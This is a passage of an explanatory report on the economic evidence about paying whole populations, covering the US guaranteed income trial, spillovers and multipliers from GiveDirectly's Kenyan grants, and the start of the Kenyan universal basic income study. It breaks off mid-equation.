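# What happens when almost everyone is paid: evidence from saturation cash transfers, Alaska's dividend and resource revenue payments

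## Why paying everyone differs from paying a few

An unconditional cash transfer is money that a government or charity gives people to spend as they like, without asking for anything in return. Its widest form is a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to every individual with no means test or work requirement. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, counts at least 122 American pilots of such payments between 2017 and 2025. Together they paid a little over 40,000 people, or about 330 per pilot. Pilots of this size are a sound way to learn how money affects the people who receive it, but a poor guide to paying a whole population, whose spending can move prices, wages and rents. Evidence on those effects comes from charities that paid entire villages, towns that paid most of their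 residents, and governments that share out oil, mining or casino revenue.

### A thousand people in nineteen counties

The research organisation OpenResearch designed an experiment in which two non-profits in Texas and Illinois paid 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, and paid a control group of 2,000 similar adults $50 a month. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million in transfers because its co-founder Sam Altman thinks a basic income may become necessary as AI replaces workers.

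*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports the results on work. The participants were 21 to 40 years old and had an average household income of about $29,900, to which the larger payment added about 40 percent. That payment was assigned at random. Compared with the control group, recipients earned about $1,800 a year less from other sources (roughly 5 percent), and their employment rate was 4.1 percentage points lower. They worked one to two hours a week less, and their partners cut back by about as much. For each dollar the programme paid, the household's other income fell by about 28 cents. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure, and their jobs were no better than those of the control group. Economists call this response the income effect, which means that people work less because they have more money,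 even though their wage hasn't changed.

The phrase "compared with the control group" matters in that summary because employment rose in both groups. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that employment among recipients rose from 58 percent when they enrolled, during the pandemic, to 72 percent at the end, while in the control group it rose from 59 to 74 percent. Without a control group, one might have credited the cash with the rise in recipients' employment.

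The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimated 4.1-point fall in employment comes from pooling surveys, which alone give 2.3 points, with state unemployment insurance records, which alone give 6.6. The July 2024 abstract, reproduced in *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gave 2.0 points and $1,500 a year. Who cut back is also disputed. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, another think tank, stresses in *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School* that people in their twenties moved time from work to education, and that the study detected no employment effect at ages 30 to 40. Vivalt and colleagues consider the same pattern by age suggestive, but their education estimates are mostly too noisy to rely on.

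These results don't show what would happen if everybody in Dallas got the money. The organisers wrote to at most one person per address, and among 3,000 participants they found only twenty groups of two or three who knew each other or shared a building. The large payments came to $12 million a year, spread over nineteen counties that include Dallas, Fort Worth and Chicago, which gave no landlord or grocer there a reason to change prices. If rents had risen, the trial would not have detected it, because recipients and controls rented from the same landlords and both groups would have paid more. In their conclusion, Vivalt and colleagues leave the effects of a programme at scale to future work.

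The direct effect of a payment is the change it causes in a recipient's life when the surrounding economy is held constant. A general equilibrium effect is a change that reaches people through prices, wages, profits or others' spending, in addition to the money they receive themselves. A spillover is an effect on people or firms that received nothing. Munro, Wager and Xu (2023) show in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* that when everybody trades in the same market, an ordinary randomized trial measures the direct effect at given market prices. The effect of treating everyone is approximately the direct effect plus an indirect effect. Estimating the indirect effect requires knowing how far the treatment pushes demand ahead of supply, how much prices must move to close the gap, and how much a price change matters to people. Researchers cannot learn any of these from a trial that pays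 scattered individuals unless they also have good estimates of how buyers and sellers respond to prices.

### What changes when the neighbours get the money too

A household's marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar of income that it spends. Sarah Miller, one of the trial's economists, summarises its companion papers on her page *New Research*. After correcting for spending that people forget to report, the team estimates that households spend 44 to 55 cents of each extra dollar on everyday goods and services and another 21 to 26 cents on longer-lasting ones. If everyone in a town is paid, most of the money is therefore spent fairly soon. Shops sell more, and if they need more workers to do it, they hire or offer higher wages.

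Recipients also want to work a little less. If one warehouse worker in ten thousand drops a shift, somebody else can take it, but if all of them do, the employer has to raise pay or lose output, and the higher pay draws some of them back. Hours could well fall less when everyone is paid than they did in the trial, even before counting the extra demand from recipients' spending.

Norms could have the opposite effect. The trial's recipients lived among people who still worked, and there is some evidence in Miller's summary of the paper on political attitudes that the money made them think work was more important. No one knows whether that would hold in a town where every neighbour received the same payment. Paying everyone also changes sharing, because relatives who get their own payments have less reason to ask for money than relatives who know about a lone recipient's payment and get nothing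 themselves.

In a crowded city, the main concern with paying everyone is higher rents. Recipients in the trial spent $32 a month more on housing, about 4 percent. That could get them a better flat, for instance, because few other tenants had extra money to bid. If every tenant bids 4 percent more for the same flats, rents rise and landlords keep the extra money until more housing is built. The payment also raised the share of households moving between labour markets by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 12 percent of control households that moved, but those movers scattered to different places. A payment that goes only to the residents of one place gives outsiders a reason to move there, which adds to the demand for housing.

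The source of the money also matters. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that the government lost about 4 cents in tax per dollar transferred because recipients worked less. That loss is modest, but donors provided the dollar itself. This is external funding, which comes from outside the economy that receives it, so no resident pays tax for it. A country that pays all its citizens out of their own taxes raises some people's spending and lowers others', and the taxes may change how much people work.

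### Two villages

A small example helps show which of these forces cancel and which compound. In a hypothetical village of 100 households, each household earns $1,000 a year, with $600 coming from selling services such as meals, haircuts and repairs to other villagers and $400 from selling crops outside the village. The households save nothing, and they spend 60 cents of every dollar on local services and 40 cents on goods from outside. A foreign donor then gives each household $100.

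Suppose first that the village has slack: workers, shops or machines that could produce more at little extra cost if more customers came. This is less artificial than it sounds. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, found that the average non-farm business in their part of rural Kenya saw 1.9 customers an hour. In the example, households take $6,000 of the donor's $10,000 to their neighbours, who spend $3,600 of it locally in turn, and so on in shrinking rounds:

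$6,000 + $3,600 + $2,160 + … = $15,000

Prices don't change, and the village produces $15,000 more in services. The transfer multiplier, which is the extra output per dollar given, is therefore 1.5. Each household ends the year with $1,250, made up of its original $1,000, $150 in new earnings and the $100 gift.

Now suppose that local output is fixed. Every barber already works all day, and no farmer can cut hair. Households still want to put 60 percent of their money into services, but there are no more services to buy, so the price has to give. If *p* is the new price as a multiple of the old one, each household has 600*p* + 400 + 100 dollars and spends 60 percent of it on services that cost 600*p*:

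600*p* = 0.6 × (600*p* + 500), which gives *p* = 1.25

Prices of services rise by 25 percent in the second village, and each household ends up with $1,250, as in the first. But nobody in the second village gets any extra haircuts, and each household gains only $100 of outside goods from the gift.

A small trial in this second village would be misleading. If only one household receives the $100, the price of services rises by a quarter of one percent. That household buys about $59 more of them, and each of its 99 neighbours buys about 60 cents less. Researchers comparing the recipient with its neighbours would report that $100 in cash raises the use of local services by about $60. If every household receives $100, use doesn't rise at all, because a general equilibrium effect of minus $60 per household cancels the direct effect of plus $60.

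| Per household, after everyone receives $100 | Village with slack | Village with fixed output |
|---|---|---|
| Money income | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| Price of local services | unchanged | up 25% |
| Quantity of local services | up 25% | unchanged |
| Quantity of outside goods | up 25% | up 25% |

Outside goods barely change in price in either village because they are tradable, meaning they can easily be brought in from elsewhere. If a hundred households buy more radios, they barely affect the price a wholesaler in the port charges. Land is the opposite case, since it can't be brought in and idle workers can't produce more of it. Suppose a tenth of each household's income, part of the 60 cents it spends locally, had always gone to rent for plots owned within the village. Each household's rent then rises from $100 to $125 in both villages, and $2,500 of the first village's $15,000 gain is higher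 rent, not extra output. Whether the higher rent hurts households depends on who owns the plots.

Transfers can also hurt people who don't receive them. A pensioner who lives on $1,000 a year sent from abroad and is overlooked by the donor loses nothing in the village with slack, leaving rent aside. In the other village, the goods she used to buy with that money now cost about $1,150.

The 25 percent price rise is an extreme case. Prices rise less if households buy more goods from outside the village as services get more expensive, or if some farmers learn to cut hair. Most real places probably have spare capacity in some trades and none in others. If the village council had funded the $100 payments by taxing each household $100, nothing would have changed in either village.

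### How researchers detect the wider effects

Randomizing whole villages instead of individuals fixes much of this problem. Everyone eligible in the chosen villages gets the money and nobody in the other villages does, so comparing the two groups of villages captures any changes in prices and wages within them.

A finer method varies the saturation, meaning the share of households or villages in an area that receives the payment. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers draw lots twice, first to give each area a saturation and then to pick the recipients within it. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) gives a small example with five clusters of five people. Two clusters have three recipients each (60 percent), two have one each (20 percent), and the last has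 none. Comparing unpaid people in the 60 percent clusters with unpaid people in the 20 percent clusters isolates the effect of neighbours' payments on people who got nothing. Comparing recipients across the same clusters shows whether a payment is worth more or less when more neighbours also receive one.

Varying the share of people paid across areas reveals spillovers, but Baird and colleagues prove that it also makes the simple comparison of paid and unpaid people less precise, so researchers need more areas. Many experiments have too few. Liu and colleagues reanalysed one in Zomba, Malawi, that offered cash to different proportions of schoolgirls in different areas. In simulations based on its data, the usual regression methods could too often give false positives for spillovers above a set limit. When they applied stricter tests to the real data, they found no statistically significant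 evidence of spillovers.

In the Kenyan experiment, "saturation" refers to the share of villages paid, not the share of households. Egger and colleagues assigned groups of villages to high or low saturation, then paid in two-thirds of the villages in high-saturation groups and one-third in low-saturation groups. Every eligible household in a paid village got the money, but only about a third of households were poor enough to be eligible. As a result, roughly 22 percent of households received money in high-saturation areas and 11 percent in low-saturation areas, which is many more than in Dallas but still far from everyone.

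Both methods assume that effects stop at the edge of the cluster. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that this is an assumption, and random assignment does not guarantee it. In Kenya it failed at the village level. The average household lived within two kilometres of seven other villages, and what happened to a business depended largely on how much money arrived nearby, regardless of which village the business was in. Egger and colleagues could detect this because of the second layer of randomization.

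When a government pays everyone in a state or province, researchers can't compare randomly chosen recipients with people who weren't chosen. Instead, they compare how the region changed after the payments began with how similar unpaid regions changed over the same period. They then have to argue that the regions would have changed in the same way without the payments. A local oil boom in the year the payments began can invalidate that argument.

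An effect that everyone in the country feels equally escapes all of these comparisons. Let *s* be the saturation of an area, *S* the average saturation of the whole country, and suppose that household income, after allowing for prices, is

*a* + *bs* + *cS*

Two areas with saturations *s*₁ and *s*₂ then differ by *b*(*s*₁ − *s*₂), because the term *cS* is the same in both and cancels, however large it is. If *b* is $100 and *c* is minus $80, even a perfectly run experiment would measure a gain of $100, but paying the whole country would produce a gain of $20.

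*c* could include the effects of national taxes, the exchange rate, the interest rate that a central bank sets in response to inflation, and the price of anything sold nationwide. Egger and colleagues count it as an advantage that their payments, at under 0.1 percent of Kenya's GDP, did not affect monetary policy or the exchange rate. That helps in measuring the local effect, but a national basic income would affect both. Researchers can test for effects that spread between areas when exposure fades with distance, as it did between the Kenyan villages, but a change in the exchange rate reaches every area at once. To estimate *c*, they need a model of the national economy or a comparison of whole countries, in which *c* is mixed with everything else that differed between them.

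The missing term matters in 2026 because the payments now under discussion would go to whole nations. *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that Altman has proposed giving people a share of the productivity AI generates and Elon Musk has argued for a government-funded "Universal High Income".

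## One-time grants to poor households in 653 Kenyan villages

The Kenyan trial took place between 2014 and 2017 in Siaya County, a farming area on Lake Victoria. The charity GiveDirectly sent about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households. Egger and colleagues then followed the money as it passed to shops, workers and neighbours.

Households qualified if their home had a thatched roof, which GiveDirectly used as a simple sign of poverty. The grant arrived by mobile phone in three payments over eight months and equalled about 75 percent of a recipient household's annual spending. GiveDirectly told recipients at the start that there would be no second grant.

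The study area had 653 villages of about 100 households each, in 84 sublocations, the administrative unit above the village. GiveDirectly gave grants in 328 of the villages, covering twice as large a share of villages in high-saturation areas as in low-saturation ones. During the twelve months when it paid out the most, the grants equalled about 16 percent of the recipient villages' annual GDP, a larger stimulus than most government programmes provide.

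GiveDirectly gave nothing to households with better roofs, and only about one household in six across the whole area received a grant. The trial shows what happens to a village economy when its poorest third receives grants. Grants that also went to millers and shopkeepers might have different effects, because these people might save more of the money or spend it in town.

The researchers typically interviewed households 19 months after the payments began and 11 months after the last one. The amounts that follow are in PPP dollars, which adjust for local prices so that one dollar buys about the same everywhere. The grant was worth $1,871.

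### From recipients to shops to neighbours

By the time of the interviews, recipients were spending $339 (13 percent) more a year than they would have without the programme, including about $134 more on food. Their houses were worth $477 (79 percent) more, and their other possessions, net of debts, were worth $183 more.

Recipients did not work less. Their households worked 1.4 hours a week more, on a base of 63, but the increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Recipients in the American trial cut their hours, but those payments lasted three years and went to far richer people.

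Most of the spending stayed local. Businesses said that 88 percent of their customers came from the same village or sublocation. In the paid villages, business revenue rose by $322 per household, or 65 percent. In the unpaid villages, it rose by $237, or 48 percent, because people from the paid villages shopped there too.

A simple comparison of paid with unpaid villages would have missed the rise in business revenue. It shows no detectable difference: minus $30, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of $103. The rise appears only when Egger and colleagues compare businesses that had a lot of money arriving within two kilometres with businesses that had little. This is a good argument for their design, but it also means that the revenue figures depend on a statistical model of how far money travels as well as on random assignment.

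Businesses spent part of the extra revenue on wages. Their wage bills rose by $76 per household in paid villages and $67 in unpaid ones, from a base of $97. Profits rose by $56 and $35, but neither increase is statistically distinguishable from zero. Few new businesses opened, and existing ones bought little new equipment. Businesses whose owners had received a grant grew no faster than the others. This suggests that businesses sold more because more customers came, rather than because the grants gave owners capital to expand.

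The wages went largely to people who had received no grant. Non-recipient households spent $335 a year more, also a rise of 13 percent. They did not fund the increase by borrowing or selling possessions, and gifts from recipients account for less than 3 percent of it. Their yearly income rose by $225, of which $183 was wages.

The grants were worth about $20 million in total. About 55,000 households received nothing, and if each spent $335 more for one year, their extra spending would total about $18 million, almost as much as the grants. But with a standard error of $123 per household, that total could plausibly be anywhere between $5 million and $32 million.

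The average also conceals differences among non-recipients. *Supplement to “General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers”* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) divides them into two groups. Households with better roofs spent $412 a year more. Thatched-roof households as poor as the recipients, but in villages randomly assigned no transfers, spent $21 more, with a standard error of $84. The researchers suggest that better-off households gained more from business and wage work.

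People probably earned more per hour rather than working more. Hourly pay among non-recipients rose by 19 cents from a base of 70 cents, though this estimate passes only a lenient statistical test. Their total working hours fell slightly, if they changed at all. The price of land, which is in fixed supply, seems to have risen by 9 to 14 percent, but that estimate is even less certain. Formal sales are rare in Siaya, so the researchers asked people what land like theirs would sell for, and the rents that people actually paid for land did not rise significantly.

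### Prices barely moved

Surveyors visited all 61 markets in and around the study area every month for at least two years. They asked three sellers of each of 70 goods, including grain, goats, nails and soap, for their prices. Egger and colleagues then compared prices in markets and months with a lot of cash arriving nearby to prices in those with little.

The grants raised prices by 0.1 percent on average. The rise was 0.4 percent in the month when the most money reached the area around a market, and the data rule out anything much above 1 percent. Prices rose 0.17 percent in isolated markets and 0.07 percent in well-connected ones. These increases are far smaller than in the hypothetical village with fixed output, where a gift of a tenth of income raised the price of services by a quarter, so Siaya looks much more like the village with slack.

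The main weakness is that, like any comparison between places, this one would miss a price rise that was equal across the whole study area. Egger and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, because the price effects they found were very local. Some of the same researchers later estimated the true price rise at about 1.3 percent, several times the published figure but still small compared with a 13 percent rise in spending. Researchers in the Philippines and in remote Mexican villages found larger price increases.

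### How large was the multiplier?

The shrinking rounds of spending in the hypothetical village with slack follow a general formula. If *m* is the share of each extra dollar that households spend on things produced locally, the transfer multiplier is

*m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = *m* / (1 − *m*)

In the hypothetical village, where *m* is 0.60, this gives 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5. For Siaya, Egger and colleagues put *m* at 0.76, which gives 0.76 / 0.24, or about 3.2.

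Over 27 months, recipients spent about 93 cents of each dollar they received, including spending on home improvements. About a fifth of that spending paid for supplies from outside the area, which left 76 cents as local income.

The 93-cent figure is uncertain because interviews began about nine months after the first payments and so missed most of the early spending. Using only the trial's own data, Egger and colleagues can account for 38 cents of each dollar, 30 of them local, and the formula would give a multiplier of only 0.43. They filled the gap with figures from an earlier GiveDirectly trial in neighbouring Rarieda, where interviewers had visited recipients in the first months. That seems reasonable, since the trial's own estimate for everyday spending in the early period is negative and people don't usually respond to a windfall by buying less food. Still, the 3.2 multiplier is best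 treated as a plausibility check, and the researchers call the 0.76 figure speculative.

For their main estimate, they added up the measured changes in the local economy over 29 months rather than using the formula. They did this first with what people and businesses spent and then with what they earned.

| Spending per dollar given | | Income per dollar given | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday household spending | 1.20 | Business profits | 1.68 |
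| Household durables and housing | 0.84 | Wages | 0.69 |
| Business investment | 0.48 | Income from capital | 0.06 |
| Business inventories | 0.07 | Business taxes | 0.04 |
| **Total** | **2.58** | **Total** | **2.47** |

The spending and income totals agree, as they should, since every dollar spent is income for someone else. Their average is 2.5, with a standard error of 1.39. Taken at face value, that error gives a 95 percent range from about −0.2 to 5.2.

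Egger and colleagues test the average against multipliers of zero and 1. If the true multiplier were zero, chance would produce a figure this high about 3 times in 100, so the grants very probably raised real output and did not just bid up prices as in the village with fixed output. If the true multiplier were 1, chance would produce such a figure about 14 times in 100, which is too often to rule out a multiplier of 1 by the usual standards. Treating the spending and income figures as two separate measurements lowers this to 7 in 100.

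Failing to rule out a multiplier of 1 matters less for a transfer than it would for government purchases. For purchases, a multiplier below 1 means that public spending pushed out some private spending. A transfer is not a purchase, and a transfer multiplier of 0.5 would still mean 50 cents of extra output for each donated dollar. A multiplier above 1 would show that people other than the recipients gained, since recipients cannot spend more than a dollar out of a dollar. But the $335 rise in non-recipients' own spending is better evidence of that, because the trial measured it directly and much more precisely.

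The estimated multiplier also depends on the assumptions. Allowing for supplies from outside lowers the spending-based estimate to about 2.05. Leaving out the poorly measured first nine months gives 2.07 from spending and 1.44 from income, while using the Rarieda data for those months gives 3.14. The income-based estimate depends heavily on a burst of profits soon after the payments, but the business surveys began only about a year and a half in. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) reports that each dollar generated about $2.50 and gives no margin of error. It would be closer to the trial's findings to say that the multiplier is probably more than zero and perhaps well above 1.

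### Were the shops half idle?

Revenue rose by half or more, while people worked about the same hours on the same land with the same machines. Egger and colleagues calculate that the extra hours of wage work could have raised output by about 5 percent at most, so something else must explain the rest of the increase.

The researchers suggest that the explanation is slack, or unused capacity. A typical village has one grain mill and one person running it, and both are idle until a customer brings maize. If twice as many customers come, the miller grinds twice as much. Mills and millers come only in whole units, so a small village ends up with more capacity than it needs. In the trial, 69 percent of non-farm businesses had only one worker. But the researchers had not measured idle time, and they called this explanation speculative.

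For *Slack and Economic Development*, Walker, Shah and colleagues (2024) went back to measure slack, surveying 4,721 businesses in rural Siaya and 659 in four busy Nairobi markets. At some businesses, interviewers stayed nearby for an hour after the survey and quietly noted whether anyone was working.

| | Rural Siaya | Nairobi markets |
|---|---|---|
| Share of observed time workers were busy | 47% | 85% |
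| Businesses that could produce 10% more at no extra cost | 37% | 3% |
| Use of machines and equipment | 64% | 70% |
| Owners' own estimate of capacity in use | 61% | 63% |

The first two rows show much idle capacity in the countryside and little in the city. The last two rows hardly differ, which does not fit that pattern, but an owner may find it hard to say what "full capacity" means for a tailor's stall. The surveys also took place between 2021 and 2024, years after the grants, so they are not direct evidence that the mills stood idle in 2015. They do make it likely, because the Kenyan economy was growing steadily during the trial, so the slack was not just the product of a recession.

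Walker and colleagues then built a model in which small businesses serve extra customers at the old price until they run out of capacity, then raise prices. They registered the model and its predictions in advance. When they simulated the Siaya grants, output rose by $1.50 per dollar and prices by 1.3 percent. The model is less convincing because the share of businesses with spare capacity is one of its inputs, which makes low inflation partly an assumption. Some of its other predictions are a fairer test. Walker and colleagues also predicted that sales would rise most in the smallest businesses and in trades that need a whole machine or worker, and the trial data showed this pattern.

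Walker and colleagues report more inflation in busy markets than in quiet ones, as one would expect if slack keeps prices down. This fits poorly with the original paper, in which Egger and colleagues found slightly more inflation in isolated markets, as one would expect if trade with the outside keeps prices down. Both differences are fractions of a percent, so neither supports a strong conclusion.

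The main rival explanation is trade: prices may have stayed flat because traders brought in more goods. Kim and VanVuren (2026), in *Slackness, Openness, and the Anatomy of Cash Transfer Multipliers*, propose a way to distinguish this from slack, meaning idle capacity in local businesses. Local spending would rise by more than local income if outside goods met the new demand, because the money would leave with the traders, but the two would rise together if idle local businesses met it. In Siaya, spending rose by 2.58 and income by 2.47, which favours slack. However, each estimate has a standard error of about 1.5, so the true gap could be considerable.

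In their model, the gains are also limited because farmers leave their fields to open stalls when the number of customers rises. Each new stall takes customers from the others, so the village sells no more than before and grows less food. The model's estimate of Siaya's multiplier is 1.6 if people can switch freely from farming to running stalls, and 2.5 if they cannot switch at all.

If slack is the right explanation, the multiplier should be smaller in places where people are already busy. Walker and colleagues simulate the same kind of transfer under more urban conditions and find less output and more inflation. In their model, larger grants also bring diminishing returns because more businesses reach capacity.

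### Fewer infant deaths

In 2023 surveyors returned to every village and asked women about all the children they had given birth to. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) uses the resulting record of more than 100,000 births. Among recipient households with a birth in 2015 to 2017, when the grants were being paid, about 19 fewer infants per thousand died before their first birthday, a rate 48 percent below the 40 per thousand in comparable unpaid villages. Deaths before age five fell by 45 percent. According to Michigan Public's *Researchers discover a secret weapon that saves babies' lives* (2025), this effect is on a par with that of vaccines and anti-malarial drugs.

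The difference in infant deaths also shows up in a simple comparison, unlike the revenue result. Infant deaths were 44 percent lower in paid villages in high-saturation areas than in unpaid villages in low-saturation areas. The two groups had similar rates before the programme, and the gap closed once the payments stopped.

The money seems to have helped mostly around the time of birth. When a payment period included the month of birth, there were about 40 fewer deaths per thousand. When the last payment came before the final three months of pregnancy, Walker and colleagues found essentially no effect. This pattern by timing is less certain than the overall fall. The method they had registered in advance gave the implausible result that cash raised deaths at every stage, and they judged that method biased and replaced it.

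Two changes in behaviour probably explain much of the fall. Hospital births rose by 45 percent, and women in late pregnancy or the first three months after birth worked 24 fewer hours a week, a cut of about half. Recipients' hours hardly changed in the trial as a whole, so the average does not show this drop among the women for whom rest mattered most. The drop may have saved lives, though economists usually count it as a drawback of cash transfers when people work less because they have more money.

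Infant survival did not clearly improve among families who received no grant, except perhaps among the poorest of those whose roofs made them ineligible. That fits the earlier finding that the spillovers went mostly to better-off households, whose babies were already less likely to die.

The timing may be encouraging for a basic income, because a monthly payment would reach every pregnancy, while a single grant helps only families who are expecting a child when it arrives. But each monthly payment would be much smaller, and a hospital birth is a large expense that comes all at once. The trial compared a grant with no grant, so it doesn't show whether the wider reach would outweigh the smaller payments.

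### Seven years later

So far, the effects of the one-time grants have at least partly lasted. In a footnote, Walker and colleagues report unpublished results in which consumption was still 10 to 13 percent higher three to seven years after the grants. GiveDirectly reports an increase of about 12 percent for recipients and says their neighbours were still spending more too. It expects ten-year results by mid-2027.

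These figures are surprisingly high. At the spending levels in the first survey, 12 percent is about $300 a year, which would be a yearly return of 16 percent on a grant of $1,871. Yet recipients had spent much of the money on better houses and furniture, and the first survey found little investment in businesses. The extra trade in the area may have sustained itself, or people may have used the money in ways the first survey did not record. There is no way to tell until the researchers publish the full results.

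Evidence from Uganda is a reason for caution. Young people who received one-time grants there earned more for at least four years, but GiveDirectly notes that the gains had largely faded by the ninth year as others caught up. The gains reappeared among men in the twelfth year, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### How much weight the result can bear

The Kenyan findings have already influenced charitable funding. GiveWell, which ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar, did not use the trial in its earlier estimate of GiveDirectly's cost-effectiveness. GiveWell (2024) raised that estimate and named the gains to non-recipients as the most important of four reasons.

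GiveWell discounted the trial's estimate of gains to non-recipients, though. In the trial, non-recipients account for 82 percent of the household part of the spending multiplier, more than four times the recipients' share. GiveWell's best guess was that gains to non-recipients are only 60 to 70 percent as large as gains to recipients. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the discount is clearly steep. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) explains that its staff started from a more sceptical view, partly because of the wider evidence, and adjusted the Kenyan result towards it.

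That seems right for a single trial with such wide margins of error. GiveWell had the same doubt in July 2022, when it recommended $1.4 million for the long-term follow-up. On its page about the grant, *University of California, Berkeley*, it said it was highly uncertain whether the spillovers and the multiplier would hold elsewhere. GiveDirectly replies that two dozen studies have found that cash for poor people can help local economies. Those studies make positive spillovers more likely, but they do little to show whether 2.5 is the right number.

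A second doubt concerns the funding, which came entirely from foreign donors, so no household in Siaya was taxed to pay for the grants. Egger and colleagues consider this useful because it lets them measure the effect of new money on its own. They also say that a national programme might not produce similar results, and that printing the money would probably affect prices differently. The trial does not measure the effect of the taxes a country would have to raise to fund such grants itself.

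Paul Niehaus, one of the five authors, co-founded GiveDirectly, was its president from 2012 to 2017 and chaired its board when the paper appeared. The authors disclose this on the first page. The study also had good safeguards: the villages that received payments were chosen by lottery, the team did its own household census instead of relying on GiveDirectly's, and it registered its main outcomes in advance. These safeguards protect the multiplier estimate least, because the team registered its plan to estimate a multiplier but did not fully specify how.

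Niehaus did not co-write the later papers on slack and infant deaths, but Egger, Miguel and Walker did, with other colleagues. A funder acting on GiveWell's recommendation helped pay for both papers. Most of the evidence comes from one group of researchers studying one set of villages. That does not suggest the findings are wrong, but only trials elsewhere can broaden the evidence.

GiveDirectly's standard programme now pays every household in a village at the same time, regardless of roof material. Egger and colleagues warn that spillovers might be weaker under this approach if better-off households spend less of the money locally.

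## Payments to every adult: Kenyan basic income villages and two districts of Malawi

In 2018 GiveDirectly began paying every adult, whatever their roof was made of, in 195 small villages in Siaya and Bomet, two poor Kenyan counties. In some villages it promised that payments would last twelve years. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports what had changed after almost two years. Faye and Niehaus, two of its five authors, are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly.

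The researchers drew lots to divide 295 villages into four groups:

| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve-year | 44 | $0.75 a day, sent monthly, for 12 years |
| Two-year | 80 | $0.75 a day, sent monthly, for 2 years |
| Lump-sum | 71 | about $500, in two parts two months apart |
| Control | 100 | nothing |

Seventy-five cents ($1.88 at purchasing power parity) buys staple food and perhaps a little health care or schooling. The average village had 52 households and 118 adults. GiveDirectly paid each adult separately, so a woman who left her husband kept her own payments. It did not pay people who moved into a village after enrollment.

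Most of the surveys took place between October 2019 and January 2020, shortly before the two-year payments ended. By then, adults in all three paid groups had received about the same amount. Two years at $0.75 a day comes to roughly $548, and the researchers set the lump sum at the up-front value of those payments, using a discount rate of 8 percent a year. People in the lump-sum and two-year villages had received 92 percent of the two-year total, and people in the twelve-year villages 87 percent. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from when the money arrived or from the promise of ten more years. The match was not perfect, since payment records show that lump-sum households received about 10 percent more.

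The paper's introduction puts the payments at about 15 percent of total spending in an unpaid village, but its conclusion says 11 percent, without explaining the difference. A rough check supports the higher figure. The average twelve-year village had received about $56,000, or $141,000 in PPP dollars. An unpaid village had 59 households by the time of the survey, each spending $7,867 a year. That makes about $930,000 over two years, of which $141,000 is 15 percent.

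### More shops and less wage work

The table compares each paid group with the unpaid villages. "Net revenue" is what enterprises, including farms, earned after subtracting all costs except the family's own labour. "n.s." marks estimates that are not statistically different from zero, even by a lenient test.

| Change relative to unpaid villages | Twelve-year | Two-year | Lump-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
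| Number of enterprises | +14% | +5% (n.s.) | +20% |
| Enterprise revenue | +41% | +15% (n.s.) | +72% |
| Enterprise net revenue | +52% | +27% | +65% |
| Household hours worked | +2% (n.s.) | +4% (n.s.) | +3% (n.s.) |
| Household income, excluding payments | +20% (n.s.) | +27% | +51% |
| Household consumption | +5% (n.s.) | +8% | +7% |
| Farm tools and livestock | +24% | +20% | +14% |
| Household goods and net savings | +13% (n.s.) | +32% | +28% |

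Most of the growth came from small shops. Villages that received no payments had about 16 non-farm businesses each. Twelve-year villages had 5.6 more, lump-sum villages 6.6 more and two-year villages 2.9 more, and most of the additional businesses were retailers. Banerjee and colleagues think much of the expansion came from selling local customers goods made elsewhere. If so, only the shopkeepers' margin on those sales stayed in the village.

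In PPP dollars, the extra net revenue in a twelve-year village was about $28,000 a year, roughly a third of the $81,000 that GiveDirectly paid there annually. A note to the paper's table labels the net revenue monthly, but only a yearly amount fits what households reported earning.

Andrew Zeitlin, a Georgetown University economist who took no part in the research, calls the study well executed in OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023). The article reports that lump-sum recipients did best, opening more businesses and earning more from them than people promised twelve years of payments. The averages point that way, but chance alone would produce such a gap about 27 times in 100 for the number of enterprises and about 65 times in 100 for net revenue. The evidence that lump sums did more than two years of monthly payments is much stronger, at least for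 the number of enterprises and their revenue.

People did not work less in total. In the twelve-year villages, the data rule out a fall of more than about 3 percent in household hours. Households there did about 100 fewer hours of paid work for others a year, a drop of 10 percent, but about 96 more hours in their own non-farm businesses. Their wage earnings fell by $276 a year, while their non-farm profits rose by $693. The shift away from wage work was smaller in the other two groups and may have been due to chance there.

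Wages also seem to have risen. Village elders reported that the going rate for hired farm work was 19 percent higher in twelve-year villages than in unpaid ones, and the rate for construction work 40 percent higher. These figures cover only the 60 percent or so of villages that hired enough outside labour to have a going rate. The lowest wage at which people said they would take a public works job rose by only about 3 percent in the twelve-year villages, so wages probably rose more because employers were competing for workers than because residents were refusing to work. Some of the workers seem to have come from other villages.

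Most of the extra consumption in the twelve-year villages was food, on which households spent 10 percent more. The extra consumption and possessions together account for perhaps half to two-thirds of the money those households had received, and gifts to relatives account for very little of the rest. The consumption figures are approximate, because surveys often miss spending and these estimates are noisy.

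### Why a long promise might do more than two years of payments

Oddly, two groups with identical monthly payments behaved differently while the payments were still arriving. Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model of lumpy investment, meaning investment that earns a return only above a minimum size, such as a market stall, which earns nothing if it is half built.

In the model, households cannot borrow. Money they save loses value, because they have no safe place to keep it that is protected from inflation. Some of them have a business opportunity, which requires a one-time cost *I*. A household's wealth *w* then changes from one period to the next as follows:

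*w*ₜ₊₁ = *R*ₜ × (*w*ₜ − *c*ₜ + *y*ₜ)
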